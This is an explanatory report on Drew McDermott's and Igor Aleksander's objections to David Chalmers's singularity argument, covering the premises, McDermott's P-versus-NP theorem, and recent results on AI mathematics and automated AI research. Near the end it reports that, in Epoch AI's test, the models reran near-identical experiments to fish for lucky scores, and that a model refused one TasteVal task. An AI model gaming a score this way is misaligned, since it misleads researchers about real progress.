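# Drew McDermott's and Igor Aleksander's objections to David Chalmers's singularity argument

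## Chalmers's argument and the 2012 symposium

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that, unless something prevents it, people will build machines as intelligent as themselves, and that within decades these will lead to machines far more intelligent than any human. Two AI researchers, Drew McDermott of Yale University and Igor Aleksander of Imperial College London, rejected the argument in a 2012 symposium on the paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers answered both in the same journal that year.

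The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983, and people have since used it for several different things, from any bewilderingly rapid technological change to a literal point where speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses it only for Good's process, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Most of the discussion until then had taken place in internet forums, popular books and privately organised workshops, and Chalmers wanted to put the idea into a form that academics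 could criticise.

### The argument

Three definitions carry it. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, which is far more demanding than the everyday sense, in which a chess program counts. AI+ is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. With the time limits written in, the argument runs:

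1. There will be AI within centuries, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI++ within centuries, give or take an extra one.

Chalmers calls the first of these the equivalence premise, the second the extension premise and the third the amplification premise. A defeater is anything, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

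Chalmers deliberately kept his time limits loose. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level machines by 2030. Chalmers thought the history of the field gave reason to doubt such dates, because the hard part was finding the right algorithms and nobody had come close. He would have been surprised to see AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. For the two later steps, he thought "within years" was a reasonable guess but wrote "within decades" to be safe.

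### What supports each premise

Chalmers offered two arguments for the equivalence premise. In the first, he argued that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as every other organ seems to be. He also argued that people will eventually be able to emulate this machine by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce a person's approximate patterns of behaviour. The emulation would then count as AI, because Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone in this argument. This let him set aside the view of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that even an emulated brain might have no mind. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

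The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should manage it much faster. Two years later, Chalmers moved this argument to a secondary role in his reply to the symposium, *The Singularity*, which has the same main title as the original paper. One commentator, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, had pointed to the complexity of evolutionary history. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had examined a subtler difficulty, that any creatures who wonder how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did evolve, so their existence is weak evidence about how likely it is to evolve.

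Chalmers's argument therefore depended mostly on emulation, and he sketched a timetable for it. He guessed that by the end of this century people would simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for any remaining internal structure and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

The case for the extension premise rests on how software normally improves. A method of making AI is extendible if it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. If people reach AI by such a method, improving the method gives AI+, more or less by definition, so the only open question is whether they will reach AI that way. Chalmers thought three methods were likely to be extendible: writing the program directly, machine learning, and artificial evolution, in which programs vary and a selection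 process keeps the better ones. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because although it produces human-level intelligence, doing it better does not produce more intelligent people.

Brain emulation does not obviously qualify either, as Chalmers conceded in 2010, since past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. The route that best supports the first premise therefore fits the second premise worst, a problem that his change of emphasis in 2012 made more prominent. His answer was that emulated brains could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, researchers could modify them, and experiments on them could show how cognition works. Any of this might help people find a method that does extend. The extension premise therefore rests on a looser claim than it first appears to, that AI will come either from an extendible method or from one that soon leads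 to an extendible method. The method needs to extend only from the level of an average person to somewhere past the most intelligent one.

The amplification premise formalizes Good's reasoning. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, whether human or artificial, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. AI₂ is a system that AI₁ creates and that exceeds AI₁ in intelligence by at least δ, AI₃ stands in the same relation to AI₂, and so on. If each system can create the next, then without a defeater it will, and enough steps lead to AI++. Beyond definitions and mathematical induction, the one substantive claim is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can build something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could have built. The general form of this claim, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in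 intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers ensures that many small steps add up to a large one by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The number of generations needed is then the logarithm of 100 to the base δ. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would be enough. The thesis therefore has to hold only for one kind of system and for a limited number of generations. To claim that this would take only decades, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

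Chalmers himself named the argument's weak points. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level. More intelligent systems might be no better as designers. Or there might be diminishing returns, with each generation improving on the last by less than the one before did. Diminishing returns worried him more than the other structural obstacles. By his own account, the argument may depend largely on whether better designers keep producing better successors.

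### Why a critic has to pick a premise

The conclusion follows logically from the three premises, so a critic who rejects it must say which premise is false and defend what denying it implies. Chalmers set the argument out in steps for this reason. For example, someone who denies the extension premise may have to hold that humans are at or near a peak of possible intelligence, or that the human ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level. Chalmers found neither view very plausible, though he did not claim to have refuted them.

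Chalmers reports that McDermott thought the singularity a poor use of attention compared with environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it. Predicting such a war also doesn't refute his argument. The war might well prevent AI++, but it would count as a defeater, and his conclusion already allows for defeaters. Chalmers expected that if anything stopped the process, it would most likely be motivation, with people or machines choosing not to create successors or preventing others from doing so.

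The allowance for defeaters is narrower than it looks, however, because the conclusion would be close to trivial if "defeater" covered anything that prevents a singularity. A ban on research counts as a defeater because it stops people from using an ability they have. Designers who run out of ideas lack the ability, so a critic who expects that is denying a premise rather than proposing a defeater. Chalmers admits that some cases are unclear, such as a shortage of energy or money, which could be classified either way.

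Chalmers also offers a second version of the argument for people who deny that any single quantity called "intelligence" could rank a person, a mouse and a machine. This version needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write programs that program better still. It also needs some other ability that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, to rise when the first one rises far enough. If both conditions hold and there is no defeater, both abilities explode. A critic can deny that the two rise together, and Chalmers regarded that as a real and open question.

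### The symposium

Uziel Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to the first issue, traces the project to a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Awret and Chalmers agreed that Chalmers's talk there would suit a special edition of the journal. Awret became guest editor and asked philosophers, scientists, AI researchers, futurists and science fiction writers for commentaries. The invited and unsolicited pieces filled two double issues in 2012. The publisher, Imprint Academic, lists thirteen commentaries in the first, including McDermott's, which is six pages long. Aleksander's seven-page commentary appeared in the second. There were 26 articles in all, followed by Chalmers's reply. The whole exchange was republished as a single book, Awret's *The Singularity* (2016).

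In the reply Chalmers sorted the articles by their attitude to a singularity:

| Attitude | Articles | AI researchers among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Hold that it is likely | 4 | Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber |
| Lean that way or discuss it with sympathy | about 11 | Ben Goertzel, Murray Shanahan, Roman Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | none |
| Wholeheartedly sceptical | about 7 | Igor Aleksander, Drew McDermott |

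That makes 25. The philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote mainly about consciousness, is missing from the sorting.

McDermott and Aleksander were the only wholehearted sceptics among the eight contributors whom Chalmers lists as AI researchers. The other six were advocates or sympathisers. The remaining five wholehearted sceptics were a philosopher, a neuroscientist, a psychiatrist, a cultural theorist and a cyberneticist, Francis Heylighen. Awret also calls Heylighen and the mathematician Burton Voorhees AI researchers, and counting them would add one sceptic and one sympathiser. Eight contributors cannot show what the field as a whole believed in 2012, especially since people who accept an invitation to write about the singularity, or who submit an article unasked, probably find the subject more interesting than their colleagues do.

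### The two critics

Both men had long experience of trying to build such systems. McDermott worked at Yale from 1976 until he retired in 2018. His obituary, Beecher & Bennett's *Drew V. McDermott* (2022), highlights his work in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and planning. Automated planning is the branch of AI research that tries to write programs that can work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. McDermott led the group that produced the field's standard notation for stating such problems. His book on consciousness, *Mind and Mechanism*, treats the mind in computational terms. He died in May 2022.

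McDermott had been warning other AI researchers about the field's promises for decades. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel in Austin, where he opened by describing a "deep unease" among the more experienced researchers, who feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He already knew Chalmers's argument when he criticised it, since Chalmers thanks him for comments in the 2010 paper.

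Aleksander's background was in hardware. In the early 1980s, he, Bruce Wilkie and John Stonham devised WISARD, one of the first free-standing machines to recognise patterns with an artificial neural network, a web of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. He went on to head electrical engineering at Imperial College London. His staff page there, *Igor Aleksander*, gives his title as emeritus professor of neural systems engineering and describes later work on machine consciousness, including design strategies for machines that might benefit from being artificially conscious. So he was hardly hostile to ambitious machines, and the title of his symposium article, *Design and the Singularity: The Philosopher's Stone of AI?*, suggests that his doubt was about design.

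This report describes both objections at second hand, chiefly from Awret's introduction and Chalmers's reply, and the two accounts do not quite match. Awret lists McDermott as a critic of the extension premise and Aleksander as a critic of the amplification premise. Chalmers answers McDermott as a critic of the amplification premise who was willing to allow AI+, and counts Aleksander among the sceptics who never really engaged with his arguments for the premises. The difference matters a good deal for McDermott's objection, because he argued that no method extends without limit, and the two premises require a method to extend to different degrees.

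## McDermott's objection that no method can be extended without limit

Extendible methods enter Chalmers's argument at only one point, in the case for the extension premise. Chalmers sets out that case in four lines:

1. If there is AI, it will come from an extendible method.
2. If AI comes from an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method that produced AI will yield AI+.
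4. So, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers thinks the second and third lines follow immediately from the definition of an extendible method, so he has only the first to defend. He sets brain emulation aside and supports the first line with the history of computing, where almost every product is soon obsolete. Programmers have been able to improve nearly every program they have written, and he expects researchers to refine a learning algorithm, or run the learning for longer, in much the same way.

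The third line doesn't follow quite as easily as Chalmers suggests. A learning method might first produce a system as intelligent as an average person, then, after a few years of improvement, one as intelligent as a good engineer, and then improve no further. The method was extendible by the definition, since improving it yielded more intelligent systems, but it never produced AI+, which has to exceed the most intelligent human. Chalmers could repair this by adding "far enough to reach AI+" to the definition. But the first line would then make a stronger claim, that whatever method first matches the average person can also be extended to surpass the most intelligent one. Either way, the argument needs a reason to expect a method to go that far, and this is where McDermott's doubts matter most.

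### Doubts about each method

Awret reports that McDermott argued against all three of Chalmers's candidates: direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who did expect a singularity, agreed with him about direct programming. McDermott also doubted that hardware was sure to keep improving. In Awret's summary, hardware designs lack a "smooth manifold", which presumably means that engineers cannot get from one generation to the next through continuous small improvements. New generations depend on breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict.

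Awret gives these verdicts with almost none of the reasoning, but Chalmers's paper contains some support for them. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would be the route to AI. He also observed that the pioneers of a method tend to make optimistic predictions and then meet disappointment, and he gave all three methods as examples. Since these methods had so often stalled below the human level, they were hardly certain to improve smoothly above it.

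Another reason for doubt, which Awret does not attribute to McDermott, is that it would be no coincidence if some methods of creating intelligence ran out at the human level. Chalmers found it implausible that people's ability to create intelligence would run out at exactly that level, presumably because that would be a coincidence. But a system that learns by imitating people has nothing left to imitate once it has matched the best of them. Artificial evolution has a similar problem, because people must devise a test that picks out the more intelligent programs, and they may be bad at ranking programs more intelligent than themselves.

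The point about hardware is a weaker objection to the extension premise. Chalmers stipulated that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence, and he thought software was the bottleneck. Hardware still matters indirectly, because learning methods tend to improve with more computation, and unpredictable hardware progress makes it harder to predict that AI+ will arrive "soon". But Chalmers allowed decades for this step, so a few breakthroughs could come late and still fall within his timeline.

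Because of a miscommunication between McDermott and the editors, the journal printed a faulty draft of his article, and he later issued a corrected text. This is another reason his exact wording is uncertain. It is unclear which version Chalmers answered. If his reply seems to miss the objection in places, he may have been answering the faulty draft.

### The theorem about P and NP

McDermott (2012) also tried to prove his general claim mathematically, in a companion report whose title states the result, that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P and NP are two classes of problems, and whether they are the same is a famous open question in computer science.

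For example, suppose a host is deciding which of three people to invite, Ann, Ben and Cara. At least one of them must come, and no two of them can come without the third. Inviting Cara alone works, and anyone can quickly check this against these conditions. The obvious way to find a list that works is to try all eight combinations. With 100 guests there would be more than 10³⁰ combinations, but checking any one list would still be quick.

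Computer scientists call an algorithm quick, or "polynomial-time", if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. Some problems in NP are "NP-complete", which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. The guest list is a small case of an NP-complete problem called 3-SAT, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes as the prototype from which computer scientists derive the others.

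Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, found by an AI system, of an algebraic counterpart called VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, cites the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade, who thinks that settling P ≠ NP will take new mathematical methods.

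McDermott used P and NP to make Chalmers's term "extendible method" precise, according to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who then worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the intelligence explosion. He required each round of improvement to yield a program that could solve, in polynomial time, every solvable case of an NP-complete problem of a certain size. That size depended polynomially on the number of rounds.

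The proof presumably runs like this. Suppose such a method exists, the sizes keep growing, and each round of improvement is quick. Someone with a guest list of any length could run the method for enough rounds to cover that length and then give the list to the resulting program. The rounds and the final program would together take only polynomial time. If the program failed to produce a valid list in the time allowed, no valid list would exist. This would be a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, so P would equal NP.

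The reasoning looks sound given McDermott's definition, but he asked for far more than Chalmers did. Muehlhauser and Salamon agree with him that P probably does not equal NP, but they reply that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, which it could do without solving every hard case quickly. Muehlhauser reported that he sent McDermott this rebuttal and that McDermott agreed with it.

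It is a good rebuttal, partly because people are probably subject to the same restriction. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, surveyed proposals for solving NP-complete problems efficiently by physical means, from soap bubbles to quantum computers, and did not believe any of them would work. If brains can't solve these problems efficiently either, the restriction is no reason to think that machines will fail to overtake them. A brilliant engineer can outperform an average one without being able to solve arbitrary NP-complete problems in polynomial time. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on such arguments, quotes Aaronson making the similar point that robots would need only better heuristics than ours (rules of thumb that work well enough most of the time) to defeat humanity.

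Heuristics can work well even on large cases of hard problems. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is as hard in theory as 3-SAT. The same essay reports that people have solved a case with 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 per cent of the best possible length.

A theoretical advance can also make no practical difference. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT and related problems that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the difficulty of 3-SAT must grow. The algorithm is still slower than polynomial time. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider 2026) showed that it amounts to trying every combination on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. So a theorem about growth rates is a poor guide to what a machine can do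 with problems of practical size.

In mathematics, for example, computers could find proofs far more quickly if P = NP and the algorithm were fast enough to use. Aaronson, in *Introducing some British people to P vs. NP*, traces this point to a letter Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956. Mathematicians have succeeded without such an algorithm. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson calls their work "extremely hit-or-miss" and credits their success to useful heuristics, both evolved and learned. The AI systems that proved VP ≠ VNP had no such general shortcut either.

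McDermott's theorem also does not restrict methods that can be extended only a finite number of times. Polynomial time describes how running time grows as problems get larger without limit. If a method stopped improving after fifty rounds, its programs would have only a finite number of cases to handle, and a large enough table of stored answers could handle them all in polynomial time.

### How far a method has to extend

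Chalmers does not discuss the theorem in his answer to McDermott, but he makes the same point about limits. He says that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that extendibility plays no part in the case for the amplification premise. He expected more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods, rather than one method to lead all the way from AI to AI++. McDermott's point about ever smaller increases applies to the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers's reply succeeds against the claim that no method can be extended without limit, because the extension premise never required such a method.

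It is harder to tell whether the extension is small. Chalmers gives a rough measure in his reply to another commentator, the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. Chalmers calculates that this would add 90 points in 300 years, and treats the result as roughly the level of AI+. The average IQ is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so a gain of 90 points would bring an average person to 190, six standard deviations above the mean. If scores followed the bell curve that far out, about one person in a billion would score that high, or about eight people alive today. A score of 190 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for "the most intelligent human".

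IQ ranks people against each other and does not measure how much harder it is to build one mind than another, so it doesn't settle how hard it would be to get from average to exceptional intelligence. There is some reason for optimism, because average and exceptional people have brains of the same general plan, and a method that can produce one may not need a fundamentally new idea to produce the other. But people have been trying to raise intelligence through education for a very long time, and no school can reliably turn an average pupil into an Einstein. The step is small compared with the leap to AI++, but an engineer can learn very little from that comparison about how much work the step involves.

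One of McDermott's doubts was left unresolved. When a reader objected that McDermott had also questioned whether existing methods are "extendible enough", Muehlhauser conceded that his and Salamon's rebuttal did not cover everything in McDermott's article, and said that Chalmers's reply was adequate for the rest. But Chalmers's reply addresses how much extension the argument needs, and gives no new evidence that any particular method can be extended that far. For that he still relied on the general tendency of software to improve, and in 2012 no learning method had come close enough to human intelligence to test it.

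### The record of machine learning

OpenAI's models have since provided a partial test in mathematics. GPT-4o, a language model released in May 2024, solved 12 per cent of that year's problems in the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students. OpenAI's o1, announced that September, solved 74 per cent. Both had learned from large amounts of text, but o1's training relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

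In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The problem had been on a list of the most important open questions in mathematics since 2000. According to the New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the work took 88 hours and used 10,000 AI agents, or copies working on the task. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP were comparable. 张 cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, who thought they went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques.

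An average adult would solve few AIME problems, if any, so the series begins somewhat above the average person's ability. It ends, a little over two years later, with a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Chalmers's premise requires about that much improvement, though the series shows it in only one ability. The series also weakens the worry about imitation, because a model trained by reinforcement learns from whether its answer is correct, even if no person has found that answer before. This works well in mathematics because a computer can often check the result. The worry still applies to some extent where human judgement is the only test of a good answer.

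It is less clear how much of the improvement came from extending one method. Reinforcement learning was an old technique, but getting it to work this well on language models probably took new ideas, and a sceptic could say that OpenAI had replaced its method along the way. Chalmers's premise leaves some room for this, since it also allows a method that soon leads to a better one. The 10,000 agents are a bigger complication, because some of the gain over a human mathematician must come from their number, and using more agents is not obviously a gain in intelligence.

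These results don't establish where the improvement will stop, because the scores so far would be the same even if learning methods stalled next year. McDermott could accept every figure and still hold that no method can be extended without limit, and he would probably be right. But to refute the extension premise, he would have needed to show a limit at or below the level of the most intelligent human, and in mathematics, at least, these systems have already passed that level.

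## Aleksander's objection that design is not understood

Good's intelligence explosion depends on the design of machines. McDermott doubted that people could keep improving a method of making AI, while Aleksander doubted that they could build a machine that designs machines well in the first place. According to Awret, Aleksander argued that this is much harder than Chalmers imagines, and that people will not in the foreseeable future build machines that design as well as they do. Chalmers reports Aleksander's view that designing a system more intelligent than people requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology, meaning a full scientific account of how people perceive, remember and reason.

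Together, these reports suggest an argument in four steps:

1. Designing machines is one of the things that people do with their intelligence.
2. To build a machine that designs as well as people do, its builders must first understand how people do it.
3. Nobody has that understanding or is close to having it.
4. So nobody will build such a machine in the foreseeable future.

Good also relied on the first step, but it can weaken his argument. If an ultraintelligent machine must be able to design, then nobody can build one until they have built a machine that designs, and design might be the last ability that machines acquire.

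In the title of his article, Aleksander asks whether design is the philosopher's stone of AI research. Alchemists hoped that this substance would turn ordinary metals into gold. The comparison suits Good's machine, which he called "the last invention that man need ever make", because that one invention would produce all the others. It also suits the complaint that design is not understood, because the alchemists knew what they wanted the stone to do but not how it could work, since they did not know what made gold different from lead. Physicists have since turned other elements into gold, in minute amounts, but only after working out what atomic nuclei consist of. But people smelted iron and brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone could explain either process. Much of the dispute is about whether people could likewise build a machine that designs machines before they understand design,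 or would have to understand it first.

### Two accounts of the objection

Awret also attributes to Aleksander the claim that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. This fits poorly with the rest of the objection, because returns can diminish only once machines are designing other machines, and the lack of a theory of design would stop them from starting. Chalmers does not mention diminishing returns when he answers Aleksander. He reports only the point about self-knowledge and the simpler claim that anyone who knows existing AI systems can see that a singularity is far off.

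The mismatch may have arisen because Awret worked from a draft, since he wrote the introduction for the first issue and Aleksander's article appeared in the second. The introduction is also imprecise in places. For example, it says AI++ would be to humans as humans are to ants, whereas Chalmers's comparison was with a mouse. Chalmers's account of the published article is probably more reliable, although it is only one paragraph long.

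One could connect the two claims. If a mind becomes harder to understand as it becomes more intelligent, each new machine would find it harder to understand itself than its predecessor did, and would use part of its extra intelligence to do so. But neither Awret nor Chalmers attributes this reasoning to Aleksander.

It is hard to tell which of Chalmers's premises Aleksander rejected. Awret places him under the amplification premise, but that premise describes what happens once AI+ exists, and a machine that designs as well as people do would come earlier. The objection doesn't clearly contradict the equivalence premise either, because AI has to match only an average human, and an average human can't design a computer. A machine that designs as well as the best engineers falls somewhere between AI and AI+, so the objection seems to bear most directly on the extension premise. Chalmers's wording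 supports this reading, since he describes complete self-knowledge as a requirement for building something more intelligent than a human.

### Building without understanding

Chalmers accepted that the AI systems of 2012 were far from human intelligence. He thought this cast doubt on predictions of AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but hardly on his own claim that it would arrive within centuries. This is fair, and the two men may not have disagreed, since people can't usually foresee several centuries of technology. But Chalmers allowed centuries only for the equivalence premise, and the extension premise allows only decades. Suppose people built AI without understanding it, and then needed another two hundred years to complete their cognitive psychology. If Aleksander was right that they could not go further until they had completed it, AI+ would arrive far too late for the extension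 premise. Chalmers therefore also had to show that people can do without complete self-knowledge or could acquire it quickly.

Chalmers's first suggestion was brain emulation. People could copy a brain's physical processes by brute force, without much theory of how it thinks, and the theory "could come later" once they could easily experiment on the copy. The reply depends heavily on those experiments, because emulation alone gives AI and not AI+. To reach AI+ this way, people would probably need to learn something about how the copy works, and Chalmers has to assume they would do so within decades.

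That assumption isn't unreasonable. Researchers could stop an emulated brain, change one connection and run it again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a living brain. However, they can already do all of this with artificial neural networks, and they still can't explain in detail how a large language model arrives at most of its answers. Easy experiments help researchers develop a theory, but they don't guarantee that one will be ready by any particular time.

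Chalmers also replied that artificial evolution and machine learning could reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one, in which case their users would not need to know how human intelligence works. Machine learning has turned out to be a much stronger counterexample than brain emulation, because nobody has yet emulated a human brain, whereas language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The people who built those models knew how to set up a network, what to train it on and how to reward correct answers, but they had no complete psychology of mathematical thought. The training produced abilities that they could not have written down as rules.

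Aleksander must have been familiar with this possibility, because his own machine, WISARD, learned to recognise patterns from examples. He and his colleagues didn't have to spell out what makes one face different from another. Presumably he thought design was different from recognition, and there is a reasonable case for that. A person training a machine to recognise faces can label the pictures because they already know the right answers. An engineer has no such answers to work from when deciding which problems are worth solving, what would count as a solution and when to give up on an idea. If people can't tell good decisions of this kind from bad ones, they can't reward a machine for making good ones.

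This objection claims less than the one Chalmers answered, but it is a better objection. It requires people to recognise good design, which is much easier than explaining it. The problem is more serious for some kinds of design than for others. In AI research, a better training method often produces a higher test score, so people can reward a machine for finding one even if they don't understand how it did so. It is harder to score how well a machine chooses which problems are worth working on.

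### How much a practitioner's judgement counts

Aleksander had spent decades building learning machines, whereas Chalmers is a philosopher. This difference is a limited reason to favour Aleksander's doubts, because another experienced builder in the symposium reached the opposite conclusion. In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that progress towards self-improving AI systems had already gone well beyond what many futurists and philosophers knew. Chalmers says that Schmidhuber relies particularly on the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's own design for a program that rewrites its code whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement.

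Chalmers observed that past experience gives reason to be wary when AI researchers make bold claims for their own frameworks, and that attempts to implement Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory. He wanted evidence that anyone could build a version capable of starting an intelligence explosion within the next century.

The Gödel machine also helps clarify what Aleksander could have meant by self-knowledge. In Schmidhuber's design, the program starts with a complete formal description of its own code and hardware, so in one sense it has perfect self-knowledge. But useful proofs are extremely hard to find. A designer needs to know which changes would improve a system, and a full description of the system doesn't provide that. An engineer can learn this from experiments without having a full explanation of why the changes help.

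Chalmers's warning was about optimists, so it applies less directly to Aleksander, who wasn't promoting a route to the singularity. But a builder can generalise too readily from the failures of familiar methods, just as an inventor can from the promise of a new one. Someone who works with current systems knows in detail what they can't do, so their judgement is valuable for the next few years. It is much less valuable for the next century, when people will probably use methods the expert has never seen. Since Aleksander and Schmidhuber disagreed so sharply, a reader in 2012 could not have settled the matter by deferring to experience. Chalmers answered Aleksander's reasons rather than deferring to his experience.

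### Machines that do AI research

Researchers can now test part of the question directly by having AI systems design AI systems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure how well a model chooses experiments and learns from their results, separately from how well it codes. The model being tested acts as a "Researcher" and describes each experiment in general terms. A second model, which is the same in every trial, acts as a "Coder" that runs the experiment and reports the results. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and did not publish them, so that no model could have seen the answers. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

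For comparison, they recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts used the same Coder under the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If that expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model was twice as efficient.

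Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts on this measure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is clearer that it led than by how much. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed the result. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert, mostly because people's time is expensive. GPT-4, from 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. Efficiency among the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 15 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found fast progress in abilities relevant to AI research, and warned that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

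These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people must understand design completely before a machine can do it. Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the experts did, although its builders had no complete theory of how researchers choose them. The models' understanding was also incomplete. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model improved on simply repeating the previous score by only about half as much as random variation would allow.

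The weaker objection, that real research often lacks the clear score TasteVal's tasks provide, holds up better. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks and found that the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. The models also coped better than the objection would suggest, building their own tests of success in almost every attempt.

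TasteVal didn't require much invention either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality, and none contained a major component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either, though 72 per cent of them combined existing techniques in a new way. The absence of invention may therefore reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours of computing more than it reflects a special human gift for design.

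TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, which researchers themselves often disagree about. Anthropic's TASTE test uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers would make the same choice only an estimated 77 per cent of the time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches, which suggests that people are still better at this part of research. Both tests score models on their agreement with people, so a model could lose marks for having a better idea than they did.

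A separate experiment required a model to do the whole job, from having an idea to showing that it works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That method came from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

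Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). By contrast, the best human researchers in TasteVal first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

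Epoch AI's test is hard because it compared the models with one successful paper, and many human researchers given the same assignment would probably have failed too. The result also doesn't clearly support Aleksander's diagnosis. Newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, based its work on a partial reconstruction of it, but they still fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. If so, one thing these systems lack is the skill of making a known design work, which engineers usually learn through practice rather than from a theory of the mind.

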